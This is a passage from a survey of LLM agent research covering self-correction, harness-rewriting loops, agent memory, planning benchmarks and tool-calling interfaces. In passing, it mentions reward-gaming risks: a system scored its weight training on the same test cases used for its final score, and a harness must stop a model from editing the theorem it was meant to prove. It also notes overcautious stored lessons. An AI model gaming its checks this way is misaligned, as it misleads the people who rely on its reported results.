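Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that a model's own judgement is a poor basis for improving its answers. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one version, they stopped a model once its answer matched the answer key, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, it fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, and GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

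This weakens some of the early evidence for reflection, including Reflexion's HotPotQA result, because that agent learned after each trial whether its answer was correct. Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from instructions that the first prompt had left out. On one writing task, a better first prompt scored 81.8%, and adding self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

Self-correction can lower a score even when the model fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula:

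```
change in accuracy = (1 - A) × R - A × H

A = accuracy before revision
R = share of wrong answers that revision fixes
H = share of right answers that revision spoils
```

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89.3% of its answers had been right to begin with. With the same two rates, a model that started at 50% would have gained about 15 points. Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning benchmark.

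### Tests and opinions

The picture changes when the agent gets feedback from outside the model. Shinn and colleagues separated the two kinds of feedback in an experiment with GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Setup | Runs tests | Writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | no | no | 60% |
| Reflection only | no | yes | 52% |
| Tests only | yes | no | 60% |
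| Reflexion | yes | yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some working code. Tests without a written explanation did not help either. Each 8-point gap represents only four problems, but the drop from reflection without tests agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues.

The model had written these tests itself, so their quality depended on how well it understood the problem. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

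Voyager used GPT-4 to judge whether each task was complete, and GPT-4 could check the character's actual inventory. Removing this check cut the number of items discovered by 73%. A model's judgment appears to be much more useful when it draws on new evidence than when the model only rereads its own answer.

### Models trained to reason

Most of the models in the early experiments had not been trained to reason at length before answering. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 such models by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model might correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3 but leave the mistake alone in its own answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error seemed to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap.

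Tsui attributes the gap to training data. The typical example in ordinary chat datasets contains no words of correction such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two datasets for reasoning models contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that several open-weight models correct errors planted in their reasoning, including some not trained for long reasoning. Both studies suggest that models have the ability before training on long reasoning, which strengthens it. However, planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

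Reasoning models reflect much more on their answers but rarely change them. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. The models spent 17% to 48% of their tokens on reflection after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and together they raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, all by changing their format.

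Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on reasoning that contained either few or many reflections. Training on more reflections improved accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were better. Their method counts a reflection only after an answer has appeared, so it misses any mistakes that a model catches before then, which may well be when reasoning models mostly correct themselves.

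Results from 2026 are more favourable to self-correction on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models a second pass without outside feedback. The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, because the model can substitute the values into the formula as it writes. On the open-ended part of a difficult reasoning benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time.

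Stav and colleagues compared two passes with a single answer. They did not compare them with another method that uses the same amount of computation, such as generating several answers and taking the most common, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Even so, the claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is now too strong. They often can when the answer is easy to check, but a strong model that reviews every answer by default has little to gain and may lose accuracy.

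### Agents that rewrite their harness

An agent can also improve its instructions, tools and control flow. Seong and colleagues describe a search loop for this, in simplified form:

```
current = starting harness
repeat K times:
    trace         = worker attempts task using current
    report, score = evaluator checks trace
    if score is the highest so far:
        best = current
    add current, report and score to history
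    current = evolution agent edits best, using history
return best
```

The evaluator scores completion first and uses speed to break ties. A second loop can improve the evaluator and the editing agent by running the first loop on many different tasks. Seong and colleagues present the design without experiments.

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, tested a related system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the harness of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One benchmark, from LawBench, involves choosing the correct criminal charge in a Chinese court case from 191 possibilities. Changes to the harness alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%; the previous record was 45.0%. The system then trained the model's weights as well and reached 70.1%. The combination also set records for the speed of a graphics-chip program and for removing noise from genetic data.

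The harness gain on LawBench came from a conventional text classifier used in the later versions, not from better legal reasoning by the language model. The classifier counts short sequences of characters and learns which ones go with each charge. The gain is real progress on the task, and writing a program that does the job better than the model is sensible, but this approach may not work for legal tasks that lack thousands of labelled examples.

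The 70.1% is harder to interpret. During weight training, the system ran its generated programs on the same 913 test cases that produced the final score, and used the programs' accuracy as the reward. The score may therefore overstate how well the system would do on new cases.

Even a loop that never trains on the test cases can overfit a benchmark, because it keeps whichever version scores highest. Liu and Han found that even identical runs can differ by several points, so a search through many equally good harnesses would probably find one that looked better by luck. A fair test needs tasks that the search did not use. Seong and colleagues include such tasks in their plan for evaluating the second loop.

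### Stored mistakes

When an agent stores a wrong conclusion, it can act on that conclusion and later treat it as evidence for the same belief. Suppose Klaus's program concludes from two brief encounters that Wolfgang dislikes him. The conclusion enters the memory stream and may score higher in retrieval than the encounters it was based on. If Klaus then plans his days to avoid Wolfgang, he will have no friendly conversations with him that might contradict it, and a later reflection can cite the first one as evidence without the program ever rechecking the two encounters.

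While Isabella was planning her Valentine's Day party, other characters suggested a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no, which Park and colleagues again attributed to instruction tuning. Over time, these suggestions changed her interests, and when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The stored conversations probably helped this change last.

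Task agents have some protection against bad lessons, because following one may cause another visible failure. Reflexion also drops old lessons as new ones arrive. Voyager's library keeps programs indefinitely, so if its judge approves a faulty program, other programs may come to depend on it. A bad entry in a playbook can last just as long, and if it only makes the agent slower or overcautious, no failed test will reveal it.

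## Planning

When Park and colleagues described the character Klaus Mueller to ChatGPT, gave it the time and asked what he should do next, it had him eat lunch at 12 pm, 12:30 and 1. Each lunch would have been believable on its own, but the program needed a plan to make the whole afternoon believable.

### Day plans in Smallville

The program plans a day from the top down. It gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and the model divides the new day into five to eight parts. For Eddy Lin, a music student, one part is working on a composition from 1 pm to 5 pm. The model then splits each part into hours, and the hours into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's break at 4 pm becomes a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The program saves the plan in the memory stream, with a place, a start time and a duration for each activity.

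At each time step, the model reads what the character has just perceived and decides whether the character should continue with the plan or react. Most observations don't change the plan. But when John saw his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieved what John knew about him, including that Eddy liked to walk while thinking about music, and the model suggested that John ask about Eddy's composition. The program then rewrote John's plan from that moment on and generated the conversation.

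With a plan, Klaus had lunch at Hobbs Cafe at 12, worked in the library at 1 and went for a walk at 3. The plan helped partly because it supplied missing information. Nothing in the original prompt showed that Klaus had already eaten, so even a much better model might have generated a second lunch.

### Whole plans, single steps and to-do lists

An agent that does tasks can plan all its steps before acting. Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method from 2023, prompts the model for a list of subgoals and then for the actions that achieve them. ReAct instead has the model choose one action at a time, after seeing the result of the last. A harness can combine the two by executing a full plan and requesting a new one only when something goes wrong.

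*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested this combination on questions that required several lookups in databases or documents. The combination was about as accurate as planning one step at a time and used far fewer tokens. But these tasks were well defined, and step-by-step planning may still be better when the agent has to explore.

Complete plans also seem to be more fragile than plans made one step at a time. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) added irrelevant tools to the ones a task required. GPT-5's score fell from 77% to 55% when it wrote a complete plan, and from 85% to 79% when it planned one step at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 79% to 67% on complete plans and by less than a point on single steps.

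Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex have used a compromise, a to-do list that the model writes through a tool call. The model ticks off items it considers done, though it may be mistaken, and adds or removes others when it learns something new. Like the outline of Eddy's day, the list leaves details to be worked out when the agent needs them. Updating the list also repeats the remaining work near the end of a long context, and the list is short enough to keep in full when the harness compacts the history.

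### Searching over branches

Whether an agent plans the whole task or one step at a time, it commits to one course of action, which can go wrong early. Suppose blocks A, B and C lie on a table, a robot hand can lift one block at a time, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting A on B first achieves half the goal, but the hand then has to take A off before it can put B on C.

Tree of Thoughts (2023) tries to avoid such mistakes by exploring several lines of reasoning at once. In one version, from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes three continuations of each partial plan, each adding one to three actions. A separate call scores them from 0 to 10, and the harness keeps the best two. After six rounds, the model completes the best partial plan.

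The search depends on accurate scores. If the model gives a high score to putting A on B, the harness may keep that branch and discard the one that leads to the shortest solution. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that keeping more branches does not remove this weakness in general. Its method, FLARE, looks ahead to revise each action's value based on its consequences, then commits to only a little of the plan before looking ahead again. RAP, an earlier successor to Tree of Thoughts, similarly uses the language model as a model of the world to predict the results of actions.

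Results for these methods conflict. *PlanU* (2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on block-stacking problems. Tree of Thoughts beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and RAP beat Tree of Thoughts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that, with three of the four models they tested, their version of Tree of Thoughts did worse than simply asking for a plan.

### PlanBench and the case against planning by language models

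The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University doubted that language models could plan at all. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested this with problems from automated planning, a field that built planning programs long before language models existed. In these problems, exact rules give each action preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For example, a hand can put down a block only if it is holding one, and is empty afterwards. A program can therefore check a plan by applying the actions in order, without anyone judging whether the plan looks sensible.

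In one problem from Blocksworld, the block-stacking part of the benchmark, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 put the yellow block on the table, then the red block, and then put the orange block on the red one. Each move takes two actions, so the plan has six. It is valid, but the red block didn't need to be moved.

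GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 such problems, each with three to five blocks, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. GPT-4 correctly predicted the state after a series of valid actions 31.8% of the time.

The benchmark also includes versions that replace terms like "block" and "stack" with misleading words or random strings. The rules stay the same, so a classical planning program does equally well with the original terms or the replacements. GPT-4 scored 4.3% on the version with misleading words, even with a solved example in the prompt.

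Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, concluded that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", which means that they piece together something similar to what they saw in training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, gave several reasons:

- A model takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the problem is, whereas real planning takes longer on harder problems.
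- A system that reasoned from the rules would not fail when the names changed.
- GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, in which neighbouring points need different colours, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers.

They also explained why other researchers had reported success. A model may be able to list what people usually do to organise a wedding, but the list becomes an executable plan only when somebody makes sure that the steps do not interfere with each other. Many of the successful demonstrations used tasks whose steps hardly interacted, or relied on a person to correct the plan.

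This was a reasonable reading of the results for GPT-4. The argument about time is weaker, because it applies only to a single token. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering can spend more computation on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues correctly replied that this changes the prompt or the training, but their reply leaves open whether a model trained differently could plan.

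### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues did not want to exclude language models from planning. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and other programs check them:

```
feedback = none
repeat up to 15 times:
    plan   = model(problem, feedback)
    errors = checkers(plan)
    if there are no errors:
        return plan
    feedback = errors
```

The feedback can be as brief as "try again" or can list every error. Checkers that test whether the plan is correct have to be reliable programs, but those that judge style can be language models. If the correctness checkers are sound, every plan the loop returns is valid under the rules they use, though the loop isn't guaranteed to return one.

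With this loop, accuracy rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It reached only about 10% on the renamed Blocksworld, because a checker cannot help much if the model never proposes a nearly correct plan. Somebody also has to write the checker, which is easy for block stacking but much harder for a task like organising a wedding.

Other systems give the search to a classical planner. In one set-up in *SokoBench* (2026), a reasoning model translates a box-pushing puzzle into a formal problem, a parser checks the translation, and a planning program solves it. A more ambitious successor, *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), has the model write a general plan that should solve every problem of a certain kind, then prove that it does in the proof-checking language Lean. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error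 and gets up to five tries. The harness also has to stop the model from editing the statement it was supposed to prove.

### Reasoning models on harder problems

The first major challenge to Kambhampati's view came from o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random ones. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this 27% of the time and usually wrote a plan anyway. The experiments cost about $42 per 100 problems, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the main sets in about a quarter of a second each on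 a personal computer.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, modelled on a 2023 competition for planning programs. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and gave the language models no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
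|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat a winner of the competition on the original problems and nearly matched it on the renamed ones. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar domain despite the random names, for instance by working out that a puzzle was Sokoban. This happened in four of the eight domains, but memory of those domains does not seem to explain the result. In the domains it recognised, Gemini solved 104 problems with the original names and 97 with random ones. In the other four, it solved 141 and 134, so the drop was seven problems in both groups.

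These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce valid plans without help. But they do not show that the models can replace classical planners, which run on a single processor core and remained well ahead in some domains. In Rovers, for example, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 problems and Gemini solved 16.

A long plan can require little search. Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers, which works for any number of blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) checked whether plans were as short as possible. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also found shortest plans when the researchers disguised the towers as an abstract graph, but it then began to fail at around 90 goal blocks.

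In that test, each tower held at most one goal block, so the model could uncover the blocks one after another. Bohnet and colleagues then put two goal blocks in each tower, which made the order of the moves matter more. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

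### Planning inside the model

Guo and colleagues describe planning as one of several abilities that developers increasingly train into the model itself. If so, explicit planning steps in the harness should add less than they used to. The evidence mostly supports this, though some of these steps added little even before reasoning models appeared.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used older models without reasoning training, since most of the planning methods date from that period. The table shows how many of 40 solvable tasks two of the models completed, with tokens averaged over all four:

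| Method | Tokens per task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the plan directly | 1,500 | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Reason step by step, then plan | 4,300 | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2,900 | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| ReAct, acting as it goes | 25,600 | 40.0% | 32.5% |

With only 40 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. ReAct was also tested under a harsh rule that ended the attempt after a single invalid action. It could have inspected the state of the world before each action, but agents of this type did so for only about 6% of their actions. Adding a critic that used the same model did not help.

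Both methods that looked useful have the model write some reasoning before the plan. Reasoning models do this without a special prompt, so an architecture built around one probably doesn't need to add this step. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and apparently offered little benefit even before reasoning models.

Keeping track of a search in files does not seem to add much to built-in reasoning either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, had open-weight models keep files of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this harness properly, it was no more accurate overall than the model's own reasoning. Larger model size and longer reasoning improved the ability to tell which actions are possible and what they would change, but barely improved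 the ability to tell which situations could be reached by any sequence of actions. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, so the largest models available may be better at the second task.

Mid-sized models can still benefit from more structure. *M-Plan* (2026) gives Qwen3-32B modules that retrieve earlier plans, extract advice about the task and revise drafts. Removing any one of them made the results worse. Without the revision module, for instance, success on formal planning tasks fell from 52.8% to 47.8%.

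An outside planner can make a much larger difference, but only for some models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, had models translate problems for a classical planner and repair the translation when it failed. On the Blocksworld problems with misleading names, GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 100% with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with or without it. GPT-5.4 may have scored low alone because it reasoned less before answering. Model size does not explain the low score, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the PlanBench tasks without the planner and GPT-5.4 only 28%. The planner did not help with trip planning, where GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with it.

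Even a model that plans well within one call needs somewhere to keep a plan that lasts for days. Eddy's schedule and a programming agent's to-do list both store such plans. Training cannot put their contents into the model's weights in advance, because they depend on what has happened so far.

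## Tool use

In Smallville, the game carried out the steps of an agent's plan, but an agent that does tasks acts through tools, which are programs the harness can run for it, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line.

### A tool call from end to end

Suppose a website shows 10 items per page and has 101 items. A function in `pages.py` should return 11 as the number of pages, but it rounds down and returns 10, so its test fails. An agent has to fix the function.

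The model first needs to know which tools it has. The harness puts a description of each one in the context, with a name, a short explanation and a *schema* that lists the inputs and their types. Fan, Zhang and colleagues gave their agents eight such tools in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026). Here is a shortened description of their file editor, in the format from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*:

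```
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "description": "Replace an exact string in a file",
  "input_schema": {
    "properties": {
      "path":     {"type": "string"},
      "old_text": {"type": "string"},
      "new_text": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old_text", "new_text"]
  }
}
```

To change the file, the model outputs a request that fits the schema:

```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
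  "id": "call_3",
  "name": "edit_file",
  "input": {
    "path": "pages.py",
    "old_text": "items // per_page",
    "new_text": "math.ceil(items / per_page)"
  }
}
```

The harness parses the request and checks it before acting. Fan and colleagues' harness rejects any path outside the project folder, blocks edits to files the agent has not yet read, and determines whether the action needs a person's permission. It then makes the change and adds the result to the history for the model's next pass. If a call fails, the harness also adds the error message to the history, so the model can try something else.

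With these tools, the whole repair might take five calls:

| Call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `bash`: run the tests | 1 failed: expected 11, got 10 |
| 2 | `read_file`: `pages.py` | `return items // per_page` |
| 3 | `edit_file`: round up instead of down | File changed. Warning: undefined name `math` |
| 4 | `edit_file`: add `import math` | File changed. No warnings |
| 5 | `bash`: run the tests | 1 passed |

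The model then reports the fix, and the loop ends. The warning after the third call comes from a checker that the harness runs after every edit to a Python file. Without the checker, the agent would have found the missing import only by running the tests again.

### ReAct and Toolformer

In 2022 models had little or no training in this format, so researchers had to demonstrate it in the prompt. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the language model PaLM-540B a few human-written worked examples, and the model continued the pattern. The examples interleaved actions with *thoughts*, such as a note that a desk lamp is probably on a desk. Formally, if A is the set of actions available in the environment and L is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L. A thought from L doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the context, where later steps can use it.

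Thoughts helped most in long tasks. In the household game later used for Reflexion, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time and the best prompt without thoughts 45%. In the simulated store WebShop, the rates were 40.0% and 30.1%. On HotpotQA, a ReAct agent that could search Wikipedia scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for a model that reasoned from memory. In a sample of failures, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the errors by the model that relied on memory and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed more often through poor reasoning (47%), including repeating the same steps in a loop, or through searches that found nothing useful (23%).

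A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributes ReAct's success in tasks like the household game to the worked examples' close resemblance to the test tasks. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could worsen the results. This casts doubt on the original explanation for the gains, but researchers still use the loop. The SWE-bench team, for instance, compares new models by running each in a simple ReAct loop.

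Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to call tools instead of prompting it with examples of the task. They started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters:

1. GPT-J proposes tool calls at various points in the text. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", it might insert a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before "29%".
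2. Software carries out the calls and records the results.
3. A filter keeps only the calls that make the following words easier to predict.
4. GPT-J trains on the text with the remaining calls included.

The filter keeps a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it is given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The calculator's answer of 0.29 makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the filter would probably keep that call. This method needs only a handful of human examples for each tool.

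On SVAMP, a set of maths word problems, Toolformer scored 29.4%, compared with 6.3% when Schick and colleagues disabled its tools and 10.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. GPT-3 still scored much higher on general knowledge questions. Toolformer also could not use one tool's result as the input to another, because the method generated each tool call in the training data independently. The method was also inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

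### Tool use in ordinary training

Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models on 3,000 ReAct attempts that had reached the right answer, each a complete sequence of thoughts, actions and results. On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a 62-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods.

Developers now train models to use tools on a much larger scale. Guo and colleagues describe how training in interactive environments builds tool use, checking and error recovery into the model's weights. The model attempts a task with real tools, and training reinforces the attempts that pass a check, such as a test suite. This teaches the model to make long chains of dependent calls, which were missing from Toolformer's data. A harness also no longer has to include examples of how to format a call.

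As a side effect, models become used to particular tools. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that developers train models together with particular harnesses. When Fan and colleagues gave Nemotron-3 30B only a command line, it kept calling tools that did not exist. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 steps to 15. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

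### Typed tools, code and the command line

A harness can offer a separate tool for each kind of action, let the model write programs that call the tools, or provide only a command line. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argues for purpose-built tools on the grounds that software designed for people suits language models badly. For example, a person can ignore irrelevant search results, but a model has to process all of them. A command line may also give no warning after a bad edit.

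SWE-agent's file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. Its search tool returned at most 50 results, and if there were more, it displayed a suggestion to narrow the query. Its editor rejected changes that introduced certain errors, such as invalid syntax. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 software faults in SWE-bench Lite with this interface, compared with 11.0% using an ordinary command line.

A search tool that displayed results one at a time, like those in many text editors, lowered the score to 12.0%, which was worse than the 15.7% with no search tool. The agent tended to step through every result and use up its budget or context window. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered the score to 12.7%.

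The same team later built mini-swe-agent, which has almost none of this tooling. According to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, its core is about 100 lines of code and its only tool is the command-line program bash. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solves 74% of SWE-bench Verified. The developers now write that much of their earlier tooling "is not needed at all" because models have improved.

That score is not comparable with SWE-agent's 18.0%, because both the model and the benchmark changed. Fan and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the interface:

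| Model | SWE-bench Verified, typed tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, typed tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The largest Nemotron did better with bash alone, and its cost per SWE-bench task fell from $2.33 to $1.11, apparently because the model combined several operations in one command. But strong models do not always do better with bash alone. Mistral Medium 3.5 ended 32.8% of its bash-only runs on SWE-bench without editing a file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with typed tools. Removing the typed tools also removed the automatic checks after each edit, which may account for some of the losses. The Terminal-Bench differences for the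 two strongest models are only five or six tasks.

Liu and Han's comparison of whole harnesses also suggests that typed tools are often unnecessary, since mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. Typed tools still help with safety, because a permission rule is easier to write for a tool that only deletes files than for a command line that can run anything.

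Code is most useful when a task involves many calls or a lot of data. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, a design in which every action is Python code. Anthropic gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budgets. With separate calls, up to 2,000 expense items enter the context, and the model has to add them up itself. The model can instead write a script that fetches the items, adds them up and prints only the names and totals of the people over budget. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, calling tools from code reduced token use by 37%.

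*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared calling tools through code with calling them separately on 119 simulated office tasks. With code, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 85.7% to 99.2%, while its tokens per task fell from about 26,600 to 4,400. Nemotron-3 Nano rose from 36.1% to 55.5%, and Gemma 4 from 86.6% to 89.1%, a difference too small to be significant. The code version also let the agent search for tools instead of reading every description in advance, which accounted for some of the token savings.

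A model that calls tools from a script writes the code to process their results before seeing them, so it needs to know what form the results will take. When Rai removed the notes on what each tool returns, the success rate with code dropped to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below their scores with separate calls. Qwen still scored 97.5%.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, and 11 did at least as well with code as with separate calls. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did much worse with code because they wrote line breaks in a form that made their scripts crash. The tools returned no real data, so the test measured whether a model can write the right calls in code, but not whether it can handle the data a tool returns.

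### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, the developers of each harness have to write a separate connection to every calendar, database and code repository their users want. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such a standard. By the time Anthropic published *Code execution with MCP*, developers had built thousands of MCP *servers*, programs that offer tools to any harness that follows the protocol.

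MCP standardises the messages between a harness and a server. One message requests the server's list of tools, and another calls a tool. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), shortened here, a harness calls a search tool:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search",
    "arguments": {"q": "otters"}
  }
}
```

The harness turns the server's list of tools into descriptions in the model's context, and turns the model's tool calls into MCP messages, so the model needs no information about the protocol. The protocol does not guarantee that a tool works well, has a clear description or is safe.

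The version of MCP released in July 2026 made each request self-contained, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. A server can also reply with a request for user input, such as confirmation before it deletes data. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the MCP software kits have passed 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems probably make many of these downloads, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

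When servers are easy to connect, the list of tools grows long. In Anthropic's example, five servers provide 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has written anything. At the Fable 5.2 price, sending them costs $0.44 for each call to the model, or about one cent when the provider can reuse its earlier computation. The July version helps make reuse possible by having servers list their tools in a fixed order, which keeps the beginning of the prompt identical. Even with reuse, the list fills more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window.

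One solution is to load tool descriptions only when the agent needs them. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a single search tool of about 500 tokens and uses it to find the others. On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, this raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Patel and colleagues found a much smaller problem with large collections. Accuracy fell by only 2.3% on average when the context held 128 tool descriptions. Their extra tools came from unrelated subjects, which probably made them easier to ignore than similar tools from real office software.

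Some programmers avoid the problem altogether. The software developer Simon Willison no longer uses MCP with programming agents, and writes in *Code execution with MCP* (2025) that command-line programs achieve the same goals more effectively. An agent with a command line can look up a program's instructions when it needs them, and its training already covers many common programs.

### Wrong calls and misleading results

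Anthropic lists choosing the wrong tool and supplying the wrong inputs as the most common failures. Tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, are easy to confuse. Inputs go wrong partly because schemas leave out conventions. For instance, a schema can require a due date to be text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". In Anthropic's tests, adding sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%.

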